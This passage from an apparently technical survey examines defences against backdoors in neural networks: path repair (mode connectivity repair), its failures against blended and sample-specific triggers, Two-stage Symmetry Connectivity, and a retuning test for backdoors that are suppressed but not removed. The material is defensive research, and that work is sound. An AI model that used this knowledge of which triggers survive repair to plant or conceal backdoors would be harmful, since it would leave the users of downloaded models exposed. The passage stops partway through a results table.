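Models use the boxes and the sentence strategies more often than they would use a backdoor. A network that relies on the box uses it on every image that has one, while a network that relies on the picture processes those images differently. The BERT models that compare words do so on ordinary sentence pairs as well as misleading ones. The models therefore consistently differ in how they process the measured data.

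This can produce a barrier even when the models give the same answers. On images with a correctly placed box, both kinds of classifier can give the right label. In the artificial data that Lubana and colleagues use for their proof, each example has two features and either one predicts the label perfectly, so two networks that rely on different features agree on every example. But if one feature needs a more complicated decision boundary than the other, the networks need different patterns of active neurons, and no reordering of the neurons gives a line of zero loss between them. If the two features are similarly complex, such a line may exist.

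A backdoor can be nearly inactive on clean inputs. A clean model and a backdoored model may then process these inputs in nearly the same way, so clean loss changes little anywhere on the straight line between their weights. A loss barrier on clean data would appear only if training the backdoor into the model had also changed how it handles clean inputs.

If the dataset also includes triggered inputs, however, the two models disagree on some of the measured inputs, so at least one of them must have a high loss there, whichever labels those inputs carry. If half the dataset is triggered and the average loss stays at or below 0.05 along the whole line, the limit c/p keeps the triggered loss at or below 0.1 for every model on the line, including both ends. A clean model and a model with a working backdoor could not both meet that limit. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured error on triggered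 inputs in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* and placed backdoored models and repaired versions of them in separate basins.

A shared loss basin is evidence about how two models behave on the dataset used to measure the loss. That evidence can extend to rare inputs if the dataset contains enough of them, or if the models' responses to them depend on something the models also do on common inputs. Clean data may contain no examples of a backdoor's trigger, and the model's response to the trigger may not depend on anything it does on common inputs. A user who finds no loss barrier on clean data between an unknown model and a trusted one therefore learns very little about whether the unknown model has a backdoor.

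## Repairing a backdoored model with a path trained on clean data

A user with only clean data cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor, but can still try to remove one. Removing a backdoor need not increase the loss on clean data, so there may be weights at which the network does its ordinary task equally well but no longer responds to the trigger. Zhao and colleagues proposed looking for such weights on a curve between two suspect models. This method is path repair, which later papers call mode connectivity repair (MCR).

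The repair method is meant for a user who downloads trained models because training a network is slow and expensive. The user has two models with the same architecture and task, and a small set of correctly labelled clean examples. Either model could have a backdoor, and the user does not know the trigger.

### From two suspect models to one repaired model

The repair has three steps:

1. The user places the two models, with weights w1 and w2, at the ends of a quadratic Bézier curve like those of Garipov and colleagues.
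2. The user trains the curve's bend point θ as they did, but on the small clean set alone. Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 passes through it.
3. The user picks one value of t, computes the model there and keeps it. The two original models and θ can then go.

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Zhao and colleagues kept the model at t = 0.1. The formula for the curve gives its weights as

φ(0.1) = 0.81·w1 + 0.18·θ + 0.01·w2.

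The repaired model is therefore still mostly the first suspect model. Its weights are w1 + 0.18·(θ − w1) + 0.01·(w2 − w1), which is the first model moved 18% of the way towards θ and 1% of the way towards the second model. The second model contributes little to this sum directly, but it affects the result through θ, because θ also has to give a low loss when t is close to 1, where w2 makes up most of the weights.

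Peng and colleagues use another form of the curve that separates the path from the training:

φ(t) = (1 − t)·w1 + t·w2 + 2t(1 − t)·θ̃, where θ̃ = θ − ½·(w1 + w2).

The first two terms are the straight line between the models, which needs no training. The clean examples affect only the last term, through θ̃, which is the deviation of θ from the midpoint of that line. At t = 0.1 the model is 0.9·w1 + 0.1·w2 + 0.18·θ̃.

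Many image networks need one more step because they contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. The averages recorded for the endpoints do not fit a model between them. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes collecting new ones by running the training data through the model once with its weights frozen. Every point on the curve needs its own averages, so measuring the loss along a curve takes longer than one pass of training.

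### Choosing a point on the curve

The user has to choose t without measuring ASR, because measuring it requires triggered inputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest using clean accuracy instead. Models very close to an endpoint are accurate but may still have its backdoor, and accuracy is usually lowest near the middle of the curve. They recommend choosing a model whose clean accuracy is about six percentage points below the endpoint's. In their experiments, where they could measure ASR, a drop of this size was enough to disable every attack they tried.

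This rule assumes a large clean test set. A user who has only the small set of clean examples can estimate accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. The user trains the curve on four fifths of the examples, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. These estimates are less stable, so Zhao and colleagues suggest allowing a drop of ten points instead of six.

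With few clean examples, however, accuracy falls so quickly along the curve that the rule can stop too early. On CIFAR-10 with 250 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 77%, eight points below the first endpoint's 85%, so the six-point rule would select a model even closer to the backdoored endpoint. With 50 images, accuracy at t = 0.1 was 63%, and the ten-point rule would also stop early. Zhao and colleagues advise using more than 50 images with cross-validation. Both thresholds also come from the attacks in a single paper. A different backdoor could persist further along the curve, and clean accuracy would not reveal it.

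### Results on backdoored image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a 26-layer residual network (ResNet) on SVHN, where the task is to recognise a digit in a photographed house number. For both datasets, they put the trigger, a white block in the corner, on 10% of the training images and used class 1 as the attacker's label. They then trained two networks on each poisoned dataset and used them as the endpoints. The SVHN endpoints had clean accuracies of 94.6% and 92.3%, and both had ASRs above 99.7%.

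They trained the curves on between 50 and 2,500 clean images taken from the original test set, which the endpoints had not seen in training, and measured the results on 5,000 other test images. They compared path repair with four alternatives:

- fine-tuning a backdoored network on the clean images;
- pruning, which here means deleting the convolutional filters that seem to matter least to the output and then retraining on the clean images;
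- training a new network from scratch on the clean images alone;
- adding random noise to the weights of a backdoored network.

The first three included 100 passes through the same clean images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent, for three sizes of clean set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | CIFAR-10, 250 | CIFAR-10, 50 | SVHN, 2,500 images | SVHN, 250 | SVHN, 50 |
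|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| Fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |
| Pruning | 88 / 43 | 82 / 79 | 81 / 82 | 96 / 80 | 91 / 92 | 89 / 94 |
| Training from scratch | 50 / 0.4 | 30 / 3.2 | 20 / 2.1 | 87 / 3 | 34 / 2.2 | 12 / 3.9 |

With 2,500 clean images, path repair reduced ASR to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on SVHN. Clean accuracy was 88% and 96% respectively, the same as for networks without a backdoor. Using fewer images reduced clean accuracy much more than it weakened the defence. On CIFAR-10, going from 2,500 images to 50 lowered clean accuracy by 25 points, but ASR never rose above 3.3%.

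The networks trained from scratch provide a baseline for ASR. They never saw the trigger, so they give triggered images the attacker's label only through ordinary mistakes. Across all sizes of clean set, they did so for 0.3% to 3.2% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 2.2% to 5% on SVHN. Most ASRs after path repair are in or near these ranges, so there is little sign of a working backdoor. The exception is SVHN with 50 images, where the ASR of 16% is about four times that of the network trained from scratch on the same images, so part of the backdoor probably still worked.

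A model with a low ASR no longer gives triggered images the attacker's label, but it could still misclassify them in other ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the model's predictions on triggered images with the true labels. Except near the curve's endpoints, the error rate on triggered images followed the error rate on clean images. The repaired models thus mostly classified triggered images as if the white block were not there.

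On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as path repair but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. On SVHN, path repair was much more effective. With 250 clean images, ASR was 4.3% after path repair and 63% after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was 89% with both methods, so a user could not have detected this difference from clean accuracy alone.

Pruning kept clean accuracy high but left most of the backdoor in place, except on CIFAR-10 with the two largest clean sets, where ASR was still 43% and 49%. Noise did worse. The noisy CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 21% and 24% and ASRs of 97% and 91%, depending on which endpoint received the noise. (Their ASR is hard to interpret at such low accuracy, because a network that put every image in class 1 would score 100%.)

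Zhao and colleagues also swapped the architectures, and the comparison became less one-sided. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 250 clean images, fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than path repair (83% against 77%) but left a higher ASR (20% against 2.3%). With a VGG network on SVHN and only 50 images, path repair was again weak, with an ASR of 22%, but fine-tuning was worse, at 61%.

Most of these figures seem to come from single runs, and some of the fine-tuning results are erratic. On SVHN with the ResNet, for example, fine-tuning left an ASR of 14% with 2,500 clean images but only 7% with 1,000. Zhao and colleagues did repeat one path-repair experiment, training ten curves for each size of clean set with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using random starting points for θ and three learning rates. At t = 0.2 with 2,500 images, clean accuracy averaged 87% (standard deviation 0.2 points) and ASR averaged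 1.2% (standard deviation 0.5 points). The outcome therefore depended little on how they trained the curve in this case, though the repeats do not show how much it depends on the endpoints.

In the same runs, going further along the curve, from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4, brought almost no benefit. With 2,500 images, ASR fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 87% to 80.5%. With 50 images, ASR rose slightly and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 40.5%. A curve trained on so few images is not really a low-loss path, at least on new images. The useful models are near its ends, where the weights are still mostly those of a backdoored network.

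Overall clean accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that repair can affect classes unevenly and that evaluations should compare each class before and after repair. Two repaired models with the same overall accuracy of 89% could therefore have become worse at recognising different digits.

### Other attacks

In these experiments, the white block always led to class 1. In a second version, which Zhao and colleagues call the all-targets attack, it led to the class after the image's true one. Networks learned this backdoor less completely, with ASRs at the endpoints of about 87% on CIFAR-10 and 91% to 92% on SVHN. As before, training a curve on clean images disabled the backdoor along most of the path.

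Path repair also worked when the two endpoint networks had trained on different poisoned datasets, one with 30% poisoned images and the other with 10%. Zhao and colleagues report a similar repair on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on an attack with no trigger, in which the attacker edits a trained network's weights so that it misclassifies a few particular images. They injected errors on four chosen images while trying to keep the network's answers the same on 996 others. This is an extreme case of rare behaviour because the attack targets only four inputs.

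These errors were easier to remove than a backdoor. Path repair removed all four with every size of clean set, on both datasets and with both architectures. With 50 clean images on CIFAR-10 and the VGG network, it kept clean accuracy at 88%. Fine-tuning also removed all four there but reached only 82%, and in several other cases it left one error in place. Random noise cut the success rate of the injected errors to between 19% and 36% on that network, although it ruined clean accuracy. The edits probably depend on precise weight values, so almost any sizeable change disrupts them. Removing injected errors is therefore weaker evidence for the method than removing a backdoor learned from thousands of examples.

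Zhao and colleagues report that path repair also resisted an attacker who anticipated it and prepared the two models accordingly.

### Whether the path or the clean training removes the backdoor

Path repair combines a curve between two models with training on clean data, and clean training can weaken a backdoor without any curve. Zhao and colleagues take path repair's advantage over fine-tuning as evidence that the curve matters. This evidence is slight for the VGG network on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 2.8% and had a lower ASR than path repair for two of the five clean sets. Path repair did better there on clean accuracy, with 88% against 84% for fine-tuning when both used 2,500 images, possibly because the repaired model draws on two trained networks and the fine-tuned model on one.

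In the other three combinations of dataset and architecture, fine-tuning left clearly more of the backdoor than path repair did when clean images were scarce. With 250 images, fine-tuning left ASRs of 20%, 30% and 63%, while path repair left between 2.3% and 9%. Path repair was therefore more reliable than fine-tuning in these experiments.

The difference may partly reflect how Zhao and colleagues set up the fine-tuning. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with the VGG network, they varied the learning rate. A large rate such as 0.05 removed the backdoor quickly but could reduce clean accuracy considerably. At a rate of 0.01 with 1,000 images, fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than path repair but left an ASR of about 40%. Similarly, Lubana and colleagues later found that networks went on using the coloured boxes after clean fine-tuning unless the learning rate was large. A larger rate might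 therefore have narrowed the gap on SVHN, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test there.

Zhao and colleagues answer that a user cannot measure ASR and so cannot find the right learning rate. This is a fair point in favour of path repair, which gave steady results across three learning rates. But a user of path repair also has to choose t without measuring ASR, and the best t varied. They reported results at t = 0.1 or 0.2 for three of the combinations and at 0.7 for the VGG network on SVHN.

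The pruning results suggest that how much clean training weakens a backdoor depends on where the training starts and how it changes the weights. The pruned and fine-tuned networks both had 100 passes through the same clean images, but on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, ASR was 43% for the pruned network and 1.5% for the fine-tuned one. A curve could matter by affecting either the starting point or the way the weights change.

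#### Random changes to the weights

To explain why the curve works, Zhao and colleagues first tested whether random changes to the weights would work too. They made 1,000 copies of one backdoored network and added noise to each, with a standard deviation equal to the absolute difference between the two endpoints. The copies had low clean accuracy and high ASR. They conclude that random search is unlikely to find a good repaired model.

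The result shows that random noise of this size is not enough to repair the network. It does not separate the effect of the curve from that of clean training, because the noisy copies had neither. The noise was also very large. If each weight receives noise as large as the difference between its values at the two endpoints, a noisy copy is about as far from the original network as the other endpoint is. The model at t = 0.1 has moved only 18% of the way to θ and 1% of the way to the other endpoint, so it is much closer to the original than the noisy copies are, unless θ is several times further from the original than the other endpoint is. Smaller random changes might preserve more clean accuracy, but the experiment does not show how they would affect the backdoor.

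#### Input gradients

The second explanation uses input gradients. The input gradient of an image is the direction in which changing its pixels raises the model's loss fastest, so it gives some idea of which parts of the image the model is sensitive to. For each image, Zhao and colleagues computed this direction for a model on the curve and for each endpoint, and measured the distance between them as

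m = |s − 1|/2,

where s is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The distance is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they are opposite. Comparing each model with the more similar of the two endpoints, they found that the distance was consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones.

This shows that the models on the curve differ from the endpoints more in how they respond to triggered images than in how they respond to clean ones. The accuracy figures already showed much the same thing. A model that has stopped using the white block should be less sensitive to it, whatever made it stop. A fine-tuned network without the backdoor might show the same pattern, so the measurement does not establish that the curve caused the change.

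The mathematical argument behind the measurement also depends on an assumption that fails for triggered images. Zhao and colleagues approximate the loss near an image by its value at the image plus a term that depends on the input gradient, so two models with the same value and similar gradients behave similarly nearby. They assume that the value is constant along the curve because the path is flat. This is roughly true for clean images near the ends. But the endpoints give triggered images the attacker's label and the repaired models do not, so the loss on those images must change along the curve, whichever label it uses.

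#### A comparison that would separate the two

A more direct test would write the curve as a straight line plus a trained deviation, then set the deviation's parameters, θ̃, to zero. The model at t = 0.1 would then be 0.9·w1 + 0.1·w2, a mixture of the two suspect networks without any clean training. Its ASR would show how much of the repair comes from mixing alone. The two endpoints learned the backdoor independently, so they probably detect the trigger with different neurons, and mixing their weights could disrupt both detectors. Zhao and colleagues tested four alternatives, but none was a mixture of this kind.

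Alternatively, the curve may help mainly by making clean training change the weights more. A backdoored network already has a low loss on clean data, so fine-tuning may barely change its weights. Two independently trained networks, however, usually have a loss barrier between them. Clean training then has to adjust θ so that the models in between work, which can change the weights a lot even at a modest learning rate. On this account, the clean examples remove the backdoor in both methods, and the distant second endpoint ensures that they have enough effect. This explanation would fit the SVHN results, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

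#### When there is only one suspect model

The account also suggests that the choice of endpoints matters, which is a concern for users who have only one suspect model. Zhao and colleagues propose that such users fine-tune a copy on clean data and train a curve between the original and the copy. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the VGG network, fine-tuning the copy for 100 passes through 2,000 clean images. With a curve trained on 250 images, the trigger had stopped working completely by t = 0.25.

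By then, the trigger no longer had any effect on the fine-tuned copy either, and the copy had a higher clean accuracy than the model at t = 0.25, so the user could have kept the copy without training a curve. The experiment does show that the backdoor can disappear early along a curve from a backdoored model to a repaired one. The repair is harder when fine-tuning has barely changed the copy, and Peng and colleagues later found a backdoor that survived along the curve in that case.

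## When the trained path keeps the backdoor, and what permuted endpoints change

The backdoors that path repair removed in 2020 all had a fixed white block as their trigger. In later tests with other triggers, the backdoor often still worked after path repair.

Nguyen and Tran (2020) reported one of these failures the same year in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. Their attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image usually has no effect on another. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.7% and an ASR of 99.3%, and it correctly classified 88.2% of images that carried triggers made for other images.

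They joined two such models by a curve trained on clean images. Along the curve, ASR and clean accuracy never differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the gap was largest at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. Any model on the curve that was accurate enough to use therefore still had a working backdoor.

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried path repair on six backdoors in a small residual network, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. At t = 0.3 it worked against three, leaving ASRs of 4.7% for a checkerboard patch, 1.6% for wavy stripes and 8.8% for a simulated reflection. The other three partly survived, with ASRs of 33% for a patch that the attacker had put only on correctly labelled images altered with adversarial noise, 41% for a small square computed from a trained network, and 64% for random noise blended over the whole image.

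Path repair left an average attack success rate of 26%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better than path repair on the blended noise, where it also left 37%. With more clean data, equal to 20% of the training data, path repair stopped nearly all six attacks.

Li and colleagues suggest that triggers with complicated noise make the path harder to train. But path training uses only clean images, so a trigger could affect training only through the endpoints' weights.

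### The 2025 comparison

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger test. For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained an 18-layer residual network on data with 5% poisoned images and gave each defence 5% of the clean training set, or 2,500 images. For path repair, they connected the backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself with a curve, trained the curve for 200 passes through the clean images, and kept the model at t = 0.4.

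Path repair cut the ASR of a white corner patch from 88.7% to 7.6%. It did little to weaken a blended trigger (a faint cartoon laid over the whole image), whose ASR fell from 99.6% to 99.0%, or a sample-specific trigger (a nearly invisible pattern computed separately for each image), whose ASR fell from 94.9% to 92.1%. Of the twelve attacks tested at this poisoning rate, only the patch ended below 15%, Peng and colleagues' threshold for a successful defence.

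Clean accuracy did not reveal these failures, since it fell by less than half a point for all three triggers. Probably no model on these curves lost enough accuracy to meet Zhao and colleagues' six-point rule for selection, since t = 0.4 is already close to the middle.

### Why a curve can keep the backdoor

Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to where the two endpoints lie. For the sample-specific trigger, they mapped the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label as the target, so a low loss means the backdoor works. The original network, its fine-tuned copy and the whole curve between them lay in the same low-loss region.

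The way the curve is trained makes this outcome likely. Their procedure starts the bend point θ at the midpoint of the two endpoints, so the curve begins as a straight line. If the endpoints share a basin on clean data, every model on that line already has a low clean loss, so training moves θ little and the curve stays close to the line. If the endpoints also share a basin on triggered data, every model on the line has the backdoor, and models on the trained curve are likely to keep it.

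The extreme case is a curve that begins and ends at the same model. This was the standard setting of Li and colleagues, who used one backdoored network w for both ends. The formula for the curve then reduces to

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)·(θ − w).

The curve runs in a straight line from w halfway to θ, then back to w. At t = 0.3, the model is 42% of the way to θ. The result is much like training a copy of the original on clean data and averaging the two.

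Even so, this setting removed three of the six backdoors. A backdoor can therefore survive when the endpoints share a basin, but it won't always, because clean training can still move θ far enough to disrupt some triggers.

Replacing the second endpoint with a fine-tuned copy raised ASR for all six attacks, by 1 to 12 points. For example, ASR rose from 64% to 71% for the blended noise and from 41% to 53% for the computed square. It is not clear why a second endpoint that had already had some clean training would make the result worse.

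### What changed since the 2020 experiments

Zhao and colleagues mostly used two separately trained endpoints, a white block as the trigger, a poisoning rate of 10%, and either a 16-layer VGG network or a 26-layer residual network. The later tests changed each of these settings, often several at once.

The trigger has the clearest effect. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison of Peng and colleagues, every attack used the same network design, poisoning rate and clean data, but the attack success rate (ASR) after path repair ranged from 7.6% for the patch to 100% for another attack.

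They also varied the poisoning rate. After repair, the patch's ASR was 2.0% when 10% of the training images were poisoned, 7.6% at 5%, and 18.1% at 1%. The blended trigger survived at all three rates, with ASRs of 93% or more. The largest change was for a trigger of wavy stripes, whose ASR rose from 1.3% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 95.8% at 5%.

The result with stripes probably arose because every training image of the attacker's class had them, not simply because more images were poisoned. This attack leaves labels unchanged and poisons only images that already belong to that class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a poisoning rate of 10% covers the whole class. At that rate the network's clean accuracy was only 84.5%, against 93.3% at the lower rate, which suggests that it had not learned to recognise the class without stripes and could still learn to do so from clean training.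 This matches the exception that Lubana and colleagues found when every original training image had a box.

Changing the architecture could reverse the outcome. With a 5% poisoning rate, Peng and colleagues repeated eight of the attacks on a 19-layer VGG network and on Inception-v3. The patch attack, which path repair had nearly removed from the residual network, kept an ASR of 55% in the VGG network and 70% in Inception-v3. By contrast, Nguyen and Tran's input-varying trigger had an ASR after repair of 95.5% in the residual network, the design they had used, but 5.4% in the VGG network and 1.4% in Inception-v3. No architecture was consistently easier to repair, and some of the variation may be chance, since the tables give one figure for each case.

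Endpoints are the most important part of Peng and colleagues' explanation, but the effect of changing them is the least tested. Li and colleagues compared an identical copy with a fine-tuned one, and neither is a separately trained network. Nguyen and Tran joined two tampered models, but did not describe how they made the second or try a different kind of endpoint. None of the three papers tests whether a trigger that survives repair with a fine-tuned copy also survives repair with a second, independently trained backdoored network. Someone with only one suspect model would not have that second network, and would need another way to get a distant endpoint.

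### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues make a distant endpoint by reordering the neurons of the suspect model. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), needs one model and a small clean dataset. For image classifiers, it works as follows:

1. The defender makes a copy of the model, with its neurons reordered to match the original's as badly as possible on the clean data.
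2. The defender trains a curve between the model and the reordered copy on the clean data, for 200 passes, and takes the model at t = 0.4.
3. The defender reorders the neurons of this new model to match those of the starting model as closely as possible.
4. The defender trains a second curve, between the starting model and the realigned one, again for 200 passes, and takes the model at t = 0.4.
5. The defender fine-tunes the result for five passes at a very small learning rate and uses it as the starting model for the next round. There are three rounds in all.

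In step 1, if x is the list of a layer's outputs for one image and P reorders it, the squared distance between the two lists is

‖x − Px‖² = 2‖x‖² − 2·x·Px.

Reordering does not change ‖x‖, so the distance is largest when the sum of the products of paired outputs is smallest. In practice, the method uses correlations between neurons over the clean data to pair each neuron with one whose activity is unlike its own. The Hungarian algorithm solves this standard assignment problem exactly for each layer in turn.

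The reordered copy still has the backdoor, but the straight line to it now mixes weights that serve unrelated functions, so models on the line do badly on both clean and triggered images. Training the curve on clean data pushes its models to classify clean images correctly again, but not to respond to the trigger. In the example Peng and colleagues plot, which uses the sample-specific trigger, loss on triggered images rose steeply along the trained curve. Clean loss rose too, so models from the first curve classify ordinary images poorly.

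The second stage recovers clean accuracy. Realignment does not change what the new model computes, but it puts corresponding neurons back in corresponding positions, so the two ends of the second curve are easier to combine. The cost is that part of the backdoor can return. At t = 0.4 the weights are

0.36·w + 0.48·θ + 0.16·w*,

where w is the starting model of the round, w* is the realigned model and θ is the second curve's bend point. The starting model, which in the first round has the full backdoor, therefore contributes more than a third of the weights directly. One round was not enough to remove the sample-specific backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate. With 10% poisoned images, one or two rounds were enough for some attacks, but at 1% the method needed all three to deal with every attack.

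#### How much the reordering contributes

TSC's three rounds, with two curves each, took 1,200 passes through the clean data, while path repair took 200 in the same comparison. Some of TSC's advantage could therefore come from extra clean training, and Peng and colleagues do not report results for repeating path repair three times without reordering.

The first curve of the first round gives a fairer comparison. It starts from the same backdoored model as path repair and has the same number of passes, but its other endpoint is the reordered copy. Towards the middle of this curve, ASR and clean accuracy both fell faster than with path repair. The distant endpoint therefore seems to weaken the backdoor, but it is less clear how much it contributes to the final result, which comes after five more curves.

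### Results and cost

The table compares TSC with path repair and with two strong defences that use no path. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model on clean data while looking for weights whose neighbours in weight space also have a low loss. SAU adversarially alters clean images and trains the model to unlearn its mistakes on them. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. The poisoning rate was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes. Peng and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet100.

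| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Path repair | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 7.6 | 92.2 / 3.5 | 89.3 / 1.7 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 93.0 / 29.6 | 90.7 / 7.7 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, sample-specific | 93.3 / 94.9 | 92.9 / 92.1 | 92.7 / 2.9 | 91.3 / 2.1 | 89.4 / 2.2 |
| ImageNet100, patch | 84.6 / 99.9 | 85.1 / 99.9 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 72.8 / 0.3 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
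| ImageNet100, blended | 84.9 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.6 | 83.9 / 82.0 | 69.2 / 0.5 | 75.9 / 6.4 |
| ImageNet100, sample-specific | 84.0 / 99.4 | 85.1 / 97.7 | 83.5 / 20.3 | 73.9 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 4.9 |

TSC brought ASR below 15% for every attack on these two datasets and on a set of German traffic signs. That threshold is generous, since CIFAR-10 networks trained only on clean images had ASRs of at most 3.2% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The 10.5% ASR for the blended trigger may mean that some of the backdoor remains, or that a cartoon laid over the whole picture confuses any classifier. Testing a clean network on the same triggered images would show which, but Peng and colleagues do not report that result.

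For most attacks, TSC lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 9 points on ImageNet100. The drop was smaller for networks with no backdoor, at 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet100. Path repair also lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet100 network without a backdoor by 3 points, but it slightly raised the accuracy of nearly all the backdoored ones. Peng and colleagues do not explain this result, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

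On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, SAU did better than TSC overall, with a lower ASR for ten of the twelve attacks and a higher clean accuracy for eleven. But it sometimes failed badly. At a 1% poisoning rate, four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still had ASRs between 16% and 36% after SAU, and clean accuracy fell to 65% in the network with the patch backdoor. SAU also left two traffic-sign networks with clean accuracies of 10% and 6%, while TSC kept every network on that dataset above 97%. On ImageNet100, SAU usually reduced accuracy more than TSC did.

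FT-SAM, by contrast, barely reduced clean accuracy, but only seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks at the 5% poisoning rate ended below 15% success, and several backdoors survived almost intact on ImageNet100. TSC was therefore the most consistent of the three, though not the best on every attack.

Peng and colleagues recommend t = 0.4 and three rounds after comparing the average results of different settings against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, so these settings probably favour TSC somewhat on that dataset. An ordinary user cannot make this comparison, because it requires triggered images. The results on the other two datasets are a better guide to how well the settings carry over.

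#### Models trained without labels

TSC can use any training method that suits the model, so unlike many other defences, it doesn't need class labels. Peng and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They put a backdoor in its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and trained the curves on about 120,000 captioned photographs. Removal was easier in models of this kind, so they used t = 0.25 and two rounds.

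Path repair left ASRs of at least 96% in these tests, while TSC reduced them to 5.3% or less. The effect on accuracy varied widely between tasks. Without any further training, the repaired model classified CIFAR-10 images with 41.6% accuracy, down from 70.0%. On a dataset of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%. Peng and colleagues think the captioned photographs resemble the everyday photographs more than CIFAR-10 images, so the model forgot some of what it needed for CIFAR-10.

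### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support their method with a theorem about three trained networks, A, B and C. Suppose that, on some dataset, every layer's outputs in B are at least as close to A's as the same layer's outputs in C are. Then the theorem's upper bound on the average loss along a curve from A to B is no higher than its upper bound for a curve from A to C.

The theorem also requires the activation function and the loss to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in their input changes their output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In addition, the matching layers of B and C must have equal norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and the same must hold for the deviations θ̃ that bend the two curves away from their straight lines.

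The first layer shows where the bound comes from. Let W_A and W_B be the first-layer weights of the two endpoints, W̃ the first-layer part of the deviation, and x an input. At a fraction t along the curve, the layer's output differs from A's by

t·(W_B − W_A)x + 2t(1 − t)·W̃x,

and the size of this difference is at most

t·‖(W_B − W_A)x‖ + 2t(1 − t)·‖W̃‖·‖x‖.

The first term grows with the distance between the endpoints' outputs. The second is the same for both curves because the deviations have equal norms. The proof extends this inequality through the remaining layers to the loss. Reordering does not change the norm of any layer, so the theorem applies to reordered copies of one network. The bound is lowest for the best-matched order and highest for the worst-matched order, which TSC uses in step 1.

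A loss with a higher upper bound can still be the lower of two losses. For example, a loss of at most 5 can be 0.1 while a loss of at most 2 is 1.9. The theorem therefore does not show whether the loss on triggered images rises when the endpoints are further apart, and it gives no lower bound that would rule out a working backdoor.

The condition on the deviations is also hard to guarantee, because training determines θ̃ separately for each curve and nothing keeps the two norms equal. The ordering still holds if the curve to the more distant endpoint also has the larger deviation in each layer, but can fail otherwise.

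The same reasoning applies to clean images, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why a second stage is needed. The theorem does not refer to the data used to train the curve, so it cannot explain why triggered loss would end up high while clean loss stays fairly low. That difference must come from training on clean images alone.

One of their experiments supports this. To test an attacker who knows about TSC, they trained a curve between a backdoored model and its reordered copy on both clean and poisoned images, adjusting the endpoints as well. The curve kept the backdoor along its whole length, so reordering alone does not force loss on triggered images to rise. When they applied TSC to one endpoint of this curve, using only clean images, the new curve took a different route and ASR fell to 9.6% or less for all eight attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100.

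## Telling a suppressed backdoor from a removed one

The comparisons of path repair, TSC and competing defences use the ASR of the purified model. This ASR is measured at one set of weights, but people who download a purified model often fine-tune it. A low ASR before fine-tuning does not show whether the backdoor will return afterwards.

A backdoor is suppressed if the purified model has a low attack success rate (ASR) but a slight change to its weights brings the behaviour back. It is removed if the purified model relearns the behaviour no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. This comparison is needed because any network can learn a backdoor from enough triggered examples, so relearning alone does not show that the backdoor survived purification.

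### The retuning test

Min and colleagues turned this comparison into a test. They purified backdoored image classifiers with several published defences, then briefly trained each purified model on an almost entirely clean set. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the set). They put clean networks through the same procedure as controls.

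Min and colleagues used only five triggered images for the corner patch, and one for noise blended over the whole picture. Ten images with the patch would have noticeably raised the attack success rate of a clean network too, and the test would no longer have distinguished a suppressed backdoor from a removed one.

The table gives ASR in per cent, before and after retuning, for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned images. ANP prunes neurons, while FST and FT-SAM fine-tune on clean images. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and trains on images that carry it. The "true trigger" row is a benchmark that comes from fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender could not normally do. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is Min and colleagues' own defence.

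| Model | Patch | Blended noise | Sample-specific | Patch, labels unchanged |
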